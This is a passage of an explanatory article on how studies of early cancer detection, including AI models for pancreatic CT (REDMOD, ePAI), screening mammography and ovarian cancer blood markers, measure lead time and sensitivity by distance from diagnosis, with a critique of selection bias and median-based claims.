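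A gap between a model's input data and the diagnosis cannot show that the model detected an existing disease rather than predicted a future one. In Razavian and Sontag's list of results, the highest AUC, 0.933, was for the supervision of a normal pregnancy. The model used laboratory tests from at least three months before the window in which the pregnancy codes had to appear. Most of those pregnancies had probably not begun by the index date, so the model must largely have recognised women who were likely to become pregnant.

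## Minimum lead times in studies of CT scans and mammograms

Researchers can cut the last few months from a health record and keep the rest, but they must keep or drop a scan whole because it shows the patient on a single day. Requiring a three-month gap between scan and diagnosis removes every scan from the three months before diagnosis. A scan from the fourth month stays in the study, even if the doctor ordered it because the patient had jaundice, and even if it shows a tumour.

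In *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer Who Underwent Imaging*, Mohamed, Umar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 600 patients at two English hospital trusts. For 46 of them, doctors had ordered a CT or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan 3 to 18 months before the diagnosis but had not discovered the cancer. All 46 scans would meet a minimum lead time of three months. On nine of them, the radiologist had reported a lesion or a change that can accompany pancreatic cancer, such as a widened duct. On another 12, a second review found a lesion that the first radiologist had missed. Doctors had ordered eight of those 12 scans because of alarm symptoms, such as jaundice or abdominal pain with weight loss. A model that flagged these 21 patients would appear to be up to 18 months ahead of the doctors, although the evidence was already visible on the scans and some of the doctors were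 already worried.

### Eligibility rules for scans

Researchers therefore add conditions about the scan itself. The table shows four that studies of pancreatic cancer use.

| Condition | What it keeps out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor ordered the scan for another reason | Scans from the search for the cancer | Vague complaints that the tumour was already causing |
| The original report was negative | Tumours that a radiologist noticed | Tumours that the radiologist overlooked |
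| A radiologist looked again and found no mass | Most overlooked tumours | Tumours that this reader also overlooked, and indirect signs such as a widened duct |
| The patient has no bile duct stent | Patients whose blocked duct doctors had already treated | Blockages that nobody had treated yet |

The reason for a scan can contain information about a patient's risk that a negative report does not. Le and colleagues used scans that emergency departments had ordered for general reasons. Ranking patients by the radiologists' summaries scored 0.527, barely better than chance, while ranking them by the reason for the scan scored 0.644. Half of the scans were taken more than 44 months before diagnosis, so few can have been ordered to look for the cancer.

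A model that uses only images is not given the scan request, but the reason for the scan can still show in the image. A patient whose doctor is investigating weight loss has less fat around the organs, and a hospital looking for a pancreatic tumour may time the contrast dye differently.

A stent leaves a more obvious trace on CT. Doctors place this small tube in a blocked bile duct to let the bile drain, and tumours in the head of the pancreas often cause the blockage. A model trained on scans that show stents could learn to recognise the stent instead of the tumour.

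### Missed tumours and invisible ones

When a tumour is missing from a radiologist's report, the radiologist may have overlooked it, or it may have been impossible for any radiologist to see. Researchers can tell which only by having someone re-examine the original images.

Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, reexamined CT scans of patients from Mayo Clinic in Florida. They found 60 patients who had a scan between one month and three years before diagnosis, leaving out any whose report had clearly noted a mass. They mixed these scans with 235 from people who did not develop the cancer within three years, and two abdominal radiologists read them all without knowing which were which. One radiologist suspected a mass in 31 of the 60 patients and three of the controls, and the other in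 30 patients and two controls.

About half of the tumours were therefore visible to a specialist who was paying attention to the pancreas. One was in an 82-year-old man who was scanned for suspected bladder or kidney stones. The original report described his pancreas as unremarkable, and doctors diagnosed cancer almost nine months later. Both reviewers suspected a mass on that scan.

One of the reviewers then learned the outcomes and graded the 48 original reports that were available. She agreed with 21, called 14 understandable misses, and judged that in 13 the radiologist should have noticed the abnormality. Misses tended to occur on scans taken closer to diagnosis. The scans were taken an average of 15.4 months before diagnosis for the reports she agreed with, 9.4 months for the understandable misses, and 6.6 months for the abnormalities she thought should have been noticed.

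Indirect signs are also less common on earlier scans. *Focal Parenchymal Atrophy of the Pancreas Is Frequently Observed*, a study of 76 patients, reports a widened or abruptly cut-off pancreatic duct on 76% of scans made at diagnosis, 27% of those from six to 12 months before, 14% of those from one to two years before and 2% of those from two to three years before.

Whether a tumour counts as missed or invisible also depends on who reviews the scan. In the study by Hoogenboom and colleagues, at least one of the two reviewers suspected a mass in 37 of the 60 patients. Both must have suspected one in 24 patients, and only one reviewer did in the other 13. The first reviewer suspected no mass in 29 patients, but the second suspected a mass in six of those. The second reviewer suspected no mass in 30, but the first suspected a mass in seven of those. If a study relied on a single reader, between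 a fifth and a quarter of the tumours it classed as invisible could be ones that a second reader would have noticed.

Mohamed and colleagues found fewer missed tumours (12 of 46 patients), even though their reviewers knew that every patient had turned out to have cancer. For another 25 patients, the reviewers either saw nothing wrong or judged the scan inadequate to rule out cancer. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The English scans were taken a median of 11 months before diagnosis, compared with about eight months in Florida, and none were taken in the last three months before diagnosis.

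An AI model can help by pointing to a missed tumour, so that a radiologist can check the spot and a surgeon may be able to act at once. In the English study, a surgeon judged that 10 of the 12 missed lesions were potentially removable on the earlier scan, but only four were on the scan that led to the diagnosis. Better human reading might achieve some of the same gain. Specialists in digestive or liver imaging had read about a third of the 46 scans but only two of the 12 with a missed lesion, though the difference was not statistically significant.

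If the tumour was invisible, nobody can check the flag by looking at the scan. The doctor has to order other tests based on a score, or wait and scan again. The possible gain in time is larger than for a visible tumour that was missed, because no improvement in ordinary reading would have found the cancer. But it is harder to know whether the cancer was present on the date of the scan.

### REDMOD

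Mukherjee and colleagues described REDMOD in *Gut* in April 2026. It is meant to detect tumours that an expert cannot see even when looking at the scan again. The original reports on the patients' scans had noted no mass or other suspicious feature.

According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, the software automatically outlines the pancreas and computes 968 measurements of its texture and brightness. The researchers kept the 40 most useful and combined them with two kinds of statistical model. Ninety percent of these 40 came from images processed with wavelet filters, which separate fine detail from coarse. The AUC was 0.82 with the filtered measurements and 0.74 without them.

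Hall (2026) explains in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that the scans showed no lesion that anyone could have marked to train REDMOD, so the researchers designed it to assess the whole pancreas. It therefore gives a score for the pancreas and does not point to a tumour.

They trained it on scans from 156 patients and 813 controls, and tested it on another 63 patients and 430 controls. In the test, the AUC was 0.82, the sensitivity 73.0% and the specificity 81.1%. In other words, it flagged about 46 of the 63 patients and 81 of the 430 controls. Sensitivity was 75% for scans from 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 75% for those from 12 to 24 months and 68% for older ones. The last figure is the least certain. If the test set had the same mix of dates as the whole study, only about 16 of its scans were that old. (The median time to diagnosis was 475 days, the same as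 MDedge reports for an earlier Mayo Clinic model, so the two studies may have shared many scans.)

Two abdominal radiologists, each with three years' experience after residency, read the same scans without help and found 38.9% of the cancers. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, they found 23%.

The comparison favours REDMOD partly because REDMOD raised more false alarms than the radiologists. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that the radiologists correctly cleared 92.2% of people without cancer, while REDMOD cleared 81.1%. A fairer test would raise REDMOD's cut-off until it matched the radiologists' specificity. The published figures allow a rough estimate of REDMOD's sensitivity at that cut-off if the scores of patients and controls both follow bell curves. If the curves have equal width, an AUC of 0.82 implies a sensitivity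 of about 45%. If the widths are chosen to fit the published sensitivity as well, the estimate is about 65%. REDMOD would still be ahead in both cases, but its advantage could be anywhere from modest to large.

The radiologists' results also complicate the claim that the disease was invisible. They flagged 39% of the patients and about 8% of the controls, so they must have seen something that distinguished the groups, even if it wasn't a mass. They may have noticed indirect signs because they knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer. Some patients in the test set may therefore have had visible disease that was overlooked in ordinary care.

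REDMOD's performance at other hospitals is known mainly for people without cancer. It correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 patients in a public collection. These results make it less likely that REDMOD separates patients from controls by recognising the scanner. A model could learn that shortcut from data like those in the study by Hoogenboom and colleagues, where two-thirds of the patients' CT scans came from outside hospitals and all of the controls' scans were done at Mayo Clinic. The reported matching for REDMOD covered age, sex and scan date but not hospital. If REDMOD had learned to associate outside scanners with cancer, it should have raised more false alarms at outside hospitals, and it did not. Specificity alone cannot show whether it finds as many cancers there.

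REDMOD's result also stayed the same for 90% to 92% of repeat scans taken some months apart. The score is therefore more than noise, but a lasting feature of a patient's pancreas would also give stable scores, whether or not it was a cancer.

BMJ Group describes the detected disease as stage 0, the earliest stage, at which abnormal cells have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Nobody examined tissue from these patients at the time of the scan, so the stage is inferred from the normal-looking pancreas and the later diagnosis. Some patients may have had a small invasive cancer at that time, and others no cancer.

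In *Seeing the unseen*, a commentary *Gut* published with the study, Michl and Roth (2026) write that doctors still diagnose this cancer mainly through late symptoms and very rarely find it by chance in patients without symptoms. They call earlier diagnosis the field's central unmet need and think AI opens "intriguing new avenues". They also describe the appeal of a method to "predict" the cancer before a lesion is visible, while the study's title calls it "detection". "Predict" is the safer word for the older scans. The commentary's title ends in a question mark, which fits the uncertain evidence so far. Mayo Clinic's prospective study, AI-PACED, is meant to test the model on patients at raised risk.

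### ePAI

*Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ePAI. It first outlines the pancreas, the nearby blood vessels and any widened ducts, then marks possible lesions, and finally classifies each one as cancer, another lesion or normal tissue. The researchers trained it on scans from 1,598 patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. None of these scans were prediagnostic. Doctors had already diagnosed the cancers in them, and radiologists had outlined the cancers. To teach the system to find very small tumours, the researchers added artificial ones made with generative AI.

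Li and colleagues first looked for prediagnostic cases among 522 patients in northern California whose pancreatic cancer was confirmed by biopsy between 2006 and 2020. They used health records and language models to find those who had an abdominal CT scan 3 to 36 months before diagnosis that was ordered for a reason unrelated to the pancreas and originally read as negative. Only 48 patients, or 9%, qualified. The same search at two hospitals in East Asia added 111, for a total of 159. One of two radiologists then reread each scan to confirm that it was of good quality and showed no focal lesion, pancreatitis or bile duct stent.

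With no further training, ePAI detected cancer in 75 of the 159 patients (47%), at a median of 347 days before diagnosis. On scans of already diagnosed cancers from outside hospitals, its sensitivity was 97%. The researchers included every eligible scan for patients who had several. If one flagged scan was enough to count a patient as detected, the system had more than one chance to detect cancer in these patients.

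ePAI marks a location, so the researchers could compare it with the location of the later tumour. The two were in the same part of the pancreas (head, body or tail) in 75% of the detected patients. That is better than chance, but random marks would match nearly half the time if 64% of both marks and tumours were in the head, as with the tumours in the REDMOD study, and the rest were evenly divided between the body and tail. If only the patients with a mark in the correct part are counted, the detection rate falls from 47% to about 35% of the 159. In the other 19 or so detected patients, ePAI may have flagged something else, such as a change caused by a tumour elsewhere in the pancreas.

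Li and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the tumours were visible. In their results, they write that radiologists did not detect the cancer in any of the prediagnostic scans, "indicating" that the lesions were "retrospectively visible but initially overlooked". But their methods required a second radiologist to find no focal lesion. The original radiologists' negative reports don't show that the lesions were visible either, because the researchers selected only scans with such reports. In the discussion, they acknowledge that some radiologists may have overlooked an abnormality, while others may have been right that there was no tumour to act on.

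ePAI's results for ducts add to the uncertainty. It found indirect changes, such as a widened duct, in 85% of the patients whose tumour it did not detect. In the study of 76 patients, duct changes were visible on at most 27% of scans before diagnosis, and the reviewers in Florida saw a widened duct on 20% to 25% of the CT scans. Either ePAI finds changes that radiologists do not recognise, or it marks many normal ducts. A rate for the controls would help settle this, but Li and colleagues do not give one.

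The study also compared ePAI with 30 readers, half of them radiologists in training. Each read 175 scans, including 99 from people without cancer and only 13 prediagnostic ones. The readers viewed the scans as videos and knew only the patients' age and sex. At least six months later, they read the same scans again with ePAI's marks.

| Scans | ePAI | Readers alone | Readers with ePAI |
|---|---|---|---|
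| Small cancers at diagnosis: sensitivity | 90.0% | 34.2% | 53.8% |
| Prediagnostic: sensitivity | 30.8% | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| No cancer: specificity | 92.9% | 95.4% | 94.8% |

The abstract reports that ePAI's sensitivity was 50.3 percentage points higher than the radiologists' "in detecting PDACs early and prediagnostic" (PDAC is the usual form of pancreatic cancer). That figure combines patients with prediagnostic scans and patients scanned at the time of diagnosis, who made up more than four-fifths of the total. Of the 13 cancers in the prediagnostic group, ePAI found four and the average radiologist found 0.7, a difference of about 25 points. With so few scans, the 95% confidence interval for ePAI's sensitivity of 30.8% runs from about 13% to 58%. The abstract also gives ePAI's specificity as 95.4%, but in the detailed results that is the specificity of the unaided radiologists.

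The last column of the table shows that it is hard to act on a flag for a tumour nobody can see. ePAI marked four of the 13 prediagnostic cancers, but readers who saw its marks identified only 1.6 on average, so they evidently rejected many of the correct marks.

### How the two studies define cases and controls

The results of the two studies are hard to compare, although both use scans from 3 to 36 months before diagnosis that radiologists had read as negative.

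| | REDMOD | ePAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediagnostic patients tested | 63 | 159 |
| Second look at the scan | No discernible mass | No focal lesion, pancreatitis or bile duct stent |
| Cancer scans used for training | Prediagnostic | Made at diagnosis, plus artificial tumours |
| Output | Score for the whole pancreas | Marked location |
| Controls | 430, matched by age, sex and scan date | 4,019, reused from the test on diagnosed cancers |
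| Sensitivity | 73% | 47% |
| Specificity | 81% | 88% |

REDMOD has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than ePAI, so part of the difference in sensitivity comes from the choice of cut-off. Training may explain more of it, because REDMOD was trained on scans like those in its test, whereas ePAI was trained on visible tumours.

Li and colleagues did not choose controls to resemble the 159 patients. More than 60% of the controls came from central Europe, which supplied none of the prediagnostic cases. This probably had little effect on overall specificity, since ePAI's specificity was 88.6% in northern California and 92.0% in East Asia. But the type of control can affect specificity a lot. In the test at Johns Hopkins, where the controls were kidney donors with an average age of 48, specificity was 98.7%, about 11 points higher than with older patients from outside hospitals. Healthy donors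 are easy to tell apart from cancer patients, and hospitals would seldom need software for that task.

The radiologists' results vary even more than the models'. Readers found 38.9% of the cancers in REDMOD's test and 5.4% in ePAI's, although both sets of scans had supposedly passed a similar second review. The ePAI readers were less specialised, worked from videos and raised fewer false alarms. The 13 ePAI scans may also have been harder to read. A claim that a model is "better than radiologists" means little without a description of the radiologists and the scans.

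### Selecting scans with negative reports

Critics of these designs can object that choosing only scans with negative reports distorts the mix of cases. When a radiologist notices a tumour on a scan for kidney stones, a diagnosis usually follows within weeks. The scan then falls inside the three-month gap, so the study excludes that patient and keeps those whose tumours radiologists missed.

Suppose 100 patients have faint tumours, and radiologists and an AI model each independently find 60 of them. The model finds 24 of the 40 that the radiologists miss. A study of those 40 patients would report a sensitivity of 60% for the model and zero for the original radiologists, although the two are equally good. A study of the 40 that the model misses would give the opposite result. Li and colleagues' statement that radiologists failed on 100% of the scans has this problem. Asking new radiologists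 to read the scans, as both teams did, makes the comparison fairer but does not fully remove the bias, because earlier radiologists had already found no tumour on the same scans in routine care.

The rules also shrink the study population. In California, Li and colleagues found 48 patients, 9% of those they started with. In Florida, 12% of patients had an earlier CT or MRI scan that qualified. People who have an abdominal scan in the three years before a cancer diagnosis are probably sicker than other patients, or see doctors more often. Length bias may also over-represent slow-growing tumours.

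In Florida, the reviewers saw signs of acute pancreatitis in 10% to 12% of the patients' CT scans and about 1% of the controls'. Li and colleagues excluded pancreatitis from both groups, which removes patients whose scans contain a real clue but also controls whose inflamed pancreas can be mistaken for cancer. A hospital that ran the software on every scan would have to deal with those false alarms.

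The selection can be defended against this objection because the selected scans are the ones on which a second reader could make a difference. If a hospital runs a model after the radiologist has finished, the model doesn't need to flag tumours the radiologist has already reported. The relevant sensitivity is then the share of the remaining tumours that the model finds, which a study of negative scans measures directly. The second look also removes tumours that were visible but overlooked, although a hospital would want the model to catch these too. Removing them makes the test harder and probably understates how many cancers the model would find in practice.

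The reply holds if the claim is that a model adds to radiologists' work, but not if the claim is that the model is better than they are. Showing that would require testing both on all the scans, including those where the radiologist succeeded. Researchers who use a second look could also keep the scans it would exclude and report those results separately. Readers would then know how much of a model's benefit comes from overlooked tumours, which doctors can confirm, and how much from invisible ones.

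### Mammograms from regular screening

Breast screening avoids many of these difficulties because most women who attend regularly have earlier images, whether or not they later develop cancer. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every two years, and two radiologists have traditionally read each mammogram.

*AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study that used this archive. Sarah Hickman, Fredrik Strand and colleagues ran three commercial AI systems on 88,963 mammograms taken between January 2008 and April 2019 from 31,394 people in four Swedish regions. Radiologists diagnosed breast cancer in 12,072 of these people, or 38.5%, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

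The researchers set each system's cut-off at 90% specificity, so that it flagged one in ten mammograms from women without cancer. They then counted how many of the women with cancer scored above the cut-off at earlier screens. The second column of the table gives the highest result among the three systems.

| Time before diagnosis | Women with cancer flagged | Estimated share with an informative sign |
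|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39.3% | 33% |
| 4 years | 25.2% | 17% |
| 6 years | 19.7% | 11% |

The third column allows for flags that have nothing to do with cancer. At this cut-off, a program scoring at random would flag 10% of the women who later had cancer. If the system flagged every woman in a share x who had an informative sign, and flagged the rest at the same 10% rate as other women, the total would be x + 0.1(1 − x). For a total of 19.7%, x is about 11%. Strand said that about 20% of breast cancers show signs visible to AI around six years before diagnosis, but by this estimate the share is closer to 11%.

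Even when a score helps predict cancer, the software may have responded to dense tissue or another sign of raised risk rather than an early tumour. The systems gave one score for each whole examination, according to HealthDay's *AI Systems Can Potentially Flag Breast Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026), so the score does not show whether the software responded to the place where the cancer later appeared.

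Repeated images help distinguish developing disease from stable risk, because a stable risk factor should not make the score climb. Strand told AuntMinnie (*AI may provide early breast cancer alerts from mammograms*) that average scores began to rise six to eight years before diagnosis and rose faster in the last two to three. Among women who remained free of cancer, the average change from one screen to the next was close to zero. A rising score is better evidence of developing disease than a single high score, but it is not conclusive, because scores from software built to predict risk also rise before diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* describes an American study that used a model of five-year risk to compare 817 women who had breast cancer with 53,197 who did not. The median score of the women with cancer rose from 2.1 six years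 before diagnosis to 6.6 at the final screen.

Another advantage of regular screens is that their dates reveal little about what a doctor suspected. Women with and without cancer have a screening mammogram because two years have passed since the last one, whereas patients have a chance CT scan because something is wrong. Researchers also do not have to discard nine in ten patients for lack of an earlier image.

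But the screening schedule affects what the intervals mean. When a screen finds a cancer, the diagnosis follows soon afterwards (within 90 days, by the Swedish study's definition), so the previous image is about two years old and the one before it about four. The result for two years before diagnosis therefore mostly tests whether AI could have found the cancer one round sooner. Any time gained would add to the lead time that screening already provides.

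The results for six years before diagnosis also come from fewer women. A woman screened every two years needs at least four mammograms to have both the one that found her cancer and one from six years earlier, but people in the study had an average of 2.8 each. Those with long histories attended screening regularly, and they could not include anyone who developed cancer in her early forties. Differences in who was tested could therefore explain part of the difference between the rows of the table.

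To limit false alarms, the researchers suggest acting only when a change in score persists across two screens, according to epocrates. This rule can be applied in regular screening but not to a single chance CT scan. If screens are two years apart, however, waiting for the second would use up about two years of the time the first flag appeared to gain.

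## Accuracy measured at each distance from diagnosis

The Swedish mammography study gave separate results for two, four and six years before diagnosis. A study that only sets a minimum lead time gives one result for all cases beyond it, so readers cannot tell whether the correct flags cluster just past that minimum. Fixing the specificity and reporting sensitivity for each band of time to diagnosis would show this. Researchers who test stored blood used this method before AI models became common, and their results show how quickly accuracy can fall as time to diagnosis increases.

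### One cut-off, several bands

Researchers first choose a specificity, such as 98%, and find the score that only 2% of the controls exceed. They then use that cut-off to measure sensitivity in each band of patients, for example those who gave blood less than one year, one to two years, and two to three years before diagnosis. Because the cut-off is the same for every band, a higher sensitivity in one band cannot come from accepting more false alarms.

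Statisticians write the same idea as a function of time. Let M be a person's score, c the cut-off and T the time from the scan or sample to the diagnosis. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* gives these definitions, in which P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that":

sensitivity at time t = P(M > c | T = t)

specificity at time t = P(M ≤ c | T > t)

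Sensitivity at 12 months is the share of patients diagnosed 12 months after the sample who scored above the cut-off. Specificity is the share of people still undiagnosed at that point who did not. Varying the cut-off, c, produces a separate ROC curve for each time t. The area under each curve is the probability that a patient diagnosed at time t had a higher score than someone still undiagnosed then. Ruth Etzioni, Margaret Pepe and colleagues helped develop such curves for markers measured before diagnosis. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017) point out in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* that the standard ROC curve treats disease status and marker value as fixed, although both change during follow-up.

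Another version of the curve counts everyone diagnosed by time t as a case, including people diagnosed the week after the sample. It suits a doctor who wants to know a patient's risk over the next three years. It is less useful for judging early detection because it again averages over patients at different distances from diagnosis.

When specificity is calculated at 12 months, a woman diagnosed two years after her blood sample counts as a control, so a flag on her sample is a false positive at 12 months but a true positive at 24. For a rare disease, there are too few such people to affect specificity much. Many studies avoid the problem by choosing controls who remain free of the disease throughout follow-up.

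### How many patients a band needs

Splitting patients into bands leaves fewer in each. If the true sensitivity is 50%, a band needs about 96 patients for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and about 24 for plus or minus 20 points. Comparing bands can require more patients than estimating sensitivity in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 33% between two bands, a study needs about 25 patients in each, and for a fall from 33% to 12%, it needs about 60 in each.

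Few studies of prediagnostic data have that many. *Prediagnostic detection of mesothelioma by circulating calretinin and mesothelin* tested two blood markers for a cancer that asbestos causes. Together, the markers detected 56% of the cancers in samples from one to six months before diagnosis, but this was five of only nine patients, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 27% to 81%.

Having few controls can also make the cut-off unreliable. With 150 controls and a specificity of 98%, the cut-off depends on the three highest control scores, so one unusual person can move it. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the controls from all bands to set a single cut-off, provided that the controls' scores do not differ between bands.

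### The expected decline

Suppose a test can find only disease that is in its detectable phase. Looking back from the diagnosis, a patient's disease was detectable at time t only if the sojourn time was longer than t. The expected sensitivity is then

sensitivity at time t = s × P(S > t)

where S is the sojourn time and s is the test's sensitivity for disease in the detectable phase. With exponential sojourn times of mean m, this becomes s × e^(−t/m). The average is over all diagnosed patients, so it doesn't give extra weight to slow disease, as a single screen would.

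The table uses a sensitivity of 90% for detectable disease. The last column adds the flags that a test with 90% specificity would raise by chance among patients whose disease was not yet detectable.

| Time before diagnosis | Mean sojourn time 1 year | Mean sojourn time 3 years | Mean 1 year, with chance flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% | 83% | 72% |
| 12 months | 33% | 64% | 39% |
| 24 months | 12% | 46% | 21% |
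| 36 months | 4% | 33% | 14% |

A steep decline in sensitivity is therefore not evidence that a test is bad. With a mean sojourn time of one year, even a test that never missed detectable disease would find only 14% of the cancers two years before diagnosis. The shape of the decline depends on how sojourn times vary. If every patient had a sojourn time of exactly one year, sensitivity would be 90% for samples from the 12 months before diagnosis and zero for earlier samples.

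The model simplifies in two ways. It assumes that s is constant, although a tumour usually becomes easier to detect as it grows, which would make the real decline steeper. It also assumes that patients diagnosed during the study have typical sojourn times. If the disease is becoming more common, patients with long sojourn times developed it in earlier years, when fewer people did, so they will be underrepresented among new diagnoses. Draisma and Rosmalen compared a model that includes this effect with one in which sojourn time is unrelated to the date of diagnosis. The choice made almost no difference for breast cancer. For prostate cancer, whose incidence rose much faster, the estimated mean sojourn time was nearly 16 years in one model and about nine in the other.

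*Sensitivity Measures in Studies of Cancer Early Detection Biomarkers* (Etzioni, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to compare sensitivity in archived samples with sensitivity for cancers that are present but undiagnosed, which is what matters for screening. Archived samples overestimated this sensitivity close to diagnosis and could underestimate it at longer intervals. Shortly before diagnosis, most tumours are near the end of their preclinical phase and relatively easy to find. Several years before, some patients have no cancer yet, but a study of archived samples still counts them as misses.

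### What a flat curve may mean

Sometimes sensitivity hardly falls as the time between data collection and diagnosis increases. The most welcome explanation is a long detectable phase. If the mean sojourn time were ten years, sensitivity would fall only from 88% at three months before diagnosis to 74% at two years.

A marker of lasting risk, such as lung damage from smoking, would also produce a flat curve. Researchers can check for this by adding bands from further back, when few patients could have had the disease. If sensitivity stays well above the false-positive rate in those bands, the model is probably using something other than a tumour. In the Swedish mammography results, after chance flags were removed, the estimated share of women with an informative sign fell by about half between two and four years before diagnosis, but by only a third between four and six. With exponential sojourn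 times, it should have fallen by the same factor over both intervals. Some of the signs at six years may therefore reflect lasting risk or a subgroup of very slow tumours.

The third explanation is a technical difference between the patients' data and the controls'. If a laboratory thawed the patients' samples more often, or a hospital scanned patients and controls on different machines, a model could separate the groups equally well at every distance from diagnosis. Matching patients with controls helps to rule this out, but extending the bands does not, because lasting risk would produce the same pattern. Swedish researchers who tested ovarian cancer markers, for example, chose controls who had given blood within three months of the patient, so that both samples had been frozen for about as long.

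Or the curve may look flat only because the bands contain few scans. REDMOD's sensitivity was 75%, 75% and 68% in its three bands. With chance flags subtracted, a decline that slow would imply a mean sojourn time of about 14 years, longer than any value in the simulation study of pancreatic cancer. But the oldest band contained only about 16 scans, so its confidence interval is roughly 44% to 86%. A sensitivity of about 44% would fit a mean sojourn time of a little over two years. The result could come from a long detectable phase, from lasting risk or from ordinary decline hidden by chance.

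Even a model that relies on a doctor's suspicion is less accurate further from diagnosis, since suspicion grows as the diagnosis approaches. A falling curve is therefore not enough to show that a model detects the disease itself. The curve is much easier to interpret if the date of the data was unrelated to the patient's symptoms.

### The coin-flip test

Studies often summarise earliness with the median time to diagnosis among the patients whom the model flagged. Imagine a set of scans spread evenly between 3 and 36 months before diagnosis, and a classifier that flips a coin for each one. It flags half of the patients at random, so its correct flags are also spread evenly, and their median is 19.5 months. An abstract could truthfully report that the coin detected half of the cancers at a median of more than a year and a half before diagnosis. (It would also flag half of the controls.)

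A real test would usually have a shorter median than the coin. On the same scans, the table's test with a mean sojourn time of one year would have a median of 10.6 months, because it detects more of the cancers that are close to diagnosis. A worse test can have a longer median. If the same test could not detect any cancers in the 12 months before diagnosis, it would find less than half as many, but its median would rise to 18.8 months.

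A paper should report the median time from scan to diagnosis for all the patients next to the median for those the model flagged. If the two are equal, the flagged patients' median reflects only when the scans were taken. If the flagged patients' median is much shorter, the model is more accurate on scans taken close to diagnosis. REDMOD's median of 475 days and ePAI's of 347 days both need this comparison, because the medians alone don't show which model detects cancer earlier.

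### Blood stored before anyone knew the outcome

The standard design for testing markers in stored samples is called prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation (PRoBE). *Adiposity, inflammation, genetic variants and risk of post-menopausal breast cancer*, which used this design, credits it to Pepe and colleagues. PRoBE is a stricter form of the nested case-control study. The people who give samples must resemble those who would eventually take the test, and the laboratory must not know which samples came from patients.

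If staff collect samples before the outcome is known, they cannot handle future patients' blood differently. *Discovery and Preclinical Validation of Salivary Transcriptomic and Proteomic Biomarkers* calls this the design's critical feature. Blinding keeps laboratory workers' expectations from affecting borderline readings. *A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* also randomised the order of sample processing within blocks and set aside 30% of the data for a final test. Both precautions would suit AI studies equally well.

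Like screening mammograms, the samples often come from routine appointments, so one taken four months before diagnosis may contain early signs of disease even if no doctor was looking for it. Some participants may still have had symptoms they had not mentioned.

### Ovarian cancer markers

Researchers have long studied blood markers for ovarian cancer this way. The most widely used is CA125, a protein found on the surface of ovarian cancer cells. *Assessing lead time of selected ovarian cancer biomarkers* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010) measured it and five other proteins in 34 patients and 70 controls. Some participants had given as many as 11 samples, and the earliest sample dated from 18 years before diagnosis. Repeated samples show how a marker changes within one person, which bands usually can't show because they compare different people. CA125 and two other markers, HE4 and mesothelin,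 began to rise three years before diagnosis, but the rise became substantial only in the last year, according to the cancer news site ecancer (2010). The phrase "detectable three years before diagnosis" would fairly describe the average levels but mislead readers about what a test could do for most patients.

Mukama, Fortner and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection*, tested 92 proteins in blood samples from a large European cohort. The samples came from 91 women who developed ovarian cancer within 18 months and from 182 controls. In the last nine months before diagnosis, nine proteins had an AUC of at least 0.70 or came close to it after correction for overfitting. Eight of the nine had looked promising in earlier studies of women who already had a diagnosis. In samples from 9 to 18 months before diagnosis, only CA125 stayed above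 0.70. HE4 had a slightly higher AUC than CA125 in the samples closer to diagnosis (0.86 against 0.84), but a lower one in the earlier samples (0.63 against 0.72). A statistical procedure that could choose freely among all 92 proteins for the earlier samples selected only CA125.

In *Predictive ability of novel glycovariant biomarkers of CA125 and CA15-3* (2026), Alexander, Ruma and colleagues followed the decline in accuracy for three years. They used plasma from 110 women in northern Sweden who later had ovarian cancer or a borderline tumour, and from 440 controls. Most of the samples came from health checks and a breast-screening cohort. The table shows how the standard CA125 test performed in both studies.

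| Study | Specificity | Time before diagnosis | Patients | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukama and colleagues | 95% | Up to 9 months | 39 | 54% (34–72%) |
| Mukama and colleagues | 95% | 9 to 18 months | 52 | 37% (21–55%) |
| Alexander and colleagues | 98% | Under 1 year | 40 | 61% (33–77%) |
| Alexander and colleagues | 98% | 1 to 2 years | 40 | 26% (8–40%) |
| Alexander and colleagues | 98% | 2 to 3 years | 30 | 6% (1–19%) |

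The Swedish figures are close to the expected decline. A test with 90% sensitivity for detectable disease, a mean sojourn time of one year and 98% specificity should flag about 58%, 22% and 10% of cases in the three bands if the samples are spread evenly within each. Alexander and colleagues also cite a recent estimate of about 12 months for the detectable phase of protein markers. The match is encouraging, but the intervals are so wide that many other combinations of sensitivity and sojourn time would also fit.

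Their results also show why sensitivity at a fixed specificity is more informative than the AUC. Two to three years before diagnosis, CA125 had an AUC of 0.64, which suggests some information remained, but at a specificity suitable for screening it found about one cancer in 17. Its sensitivity over the whole three years was 29%, which is close to its sensitivity in the middle band but not in the other bands.

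The study's main aim was to test forms of CA125 and a related protein that carry altered sugar chains. These variants had outperformed the standard CA125 test in the team's earlier work on samples taken at diagnosis, but they did not do so in the prediagnostic samples. The timing of the samples may not be the only reason, because the earlier controls were women having surgery for benign ovarian conditions, while the new ones came from the general population. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the variants may be better at telling cancer from benign disease, which is a different task from finding cancer among healthy women.

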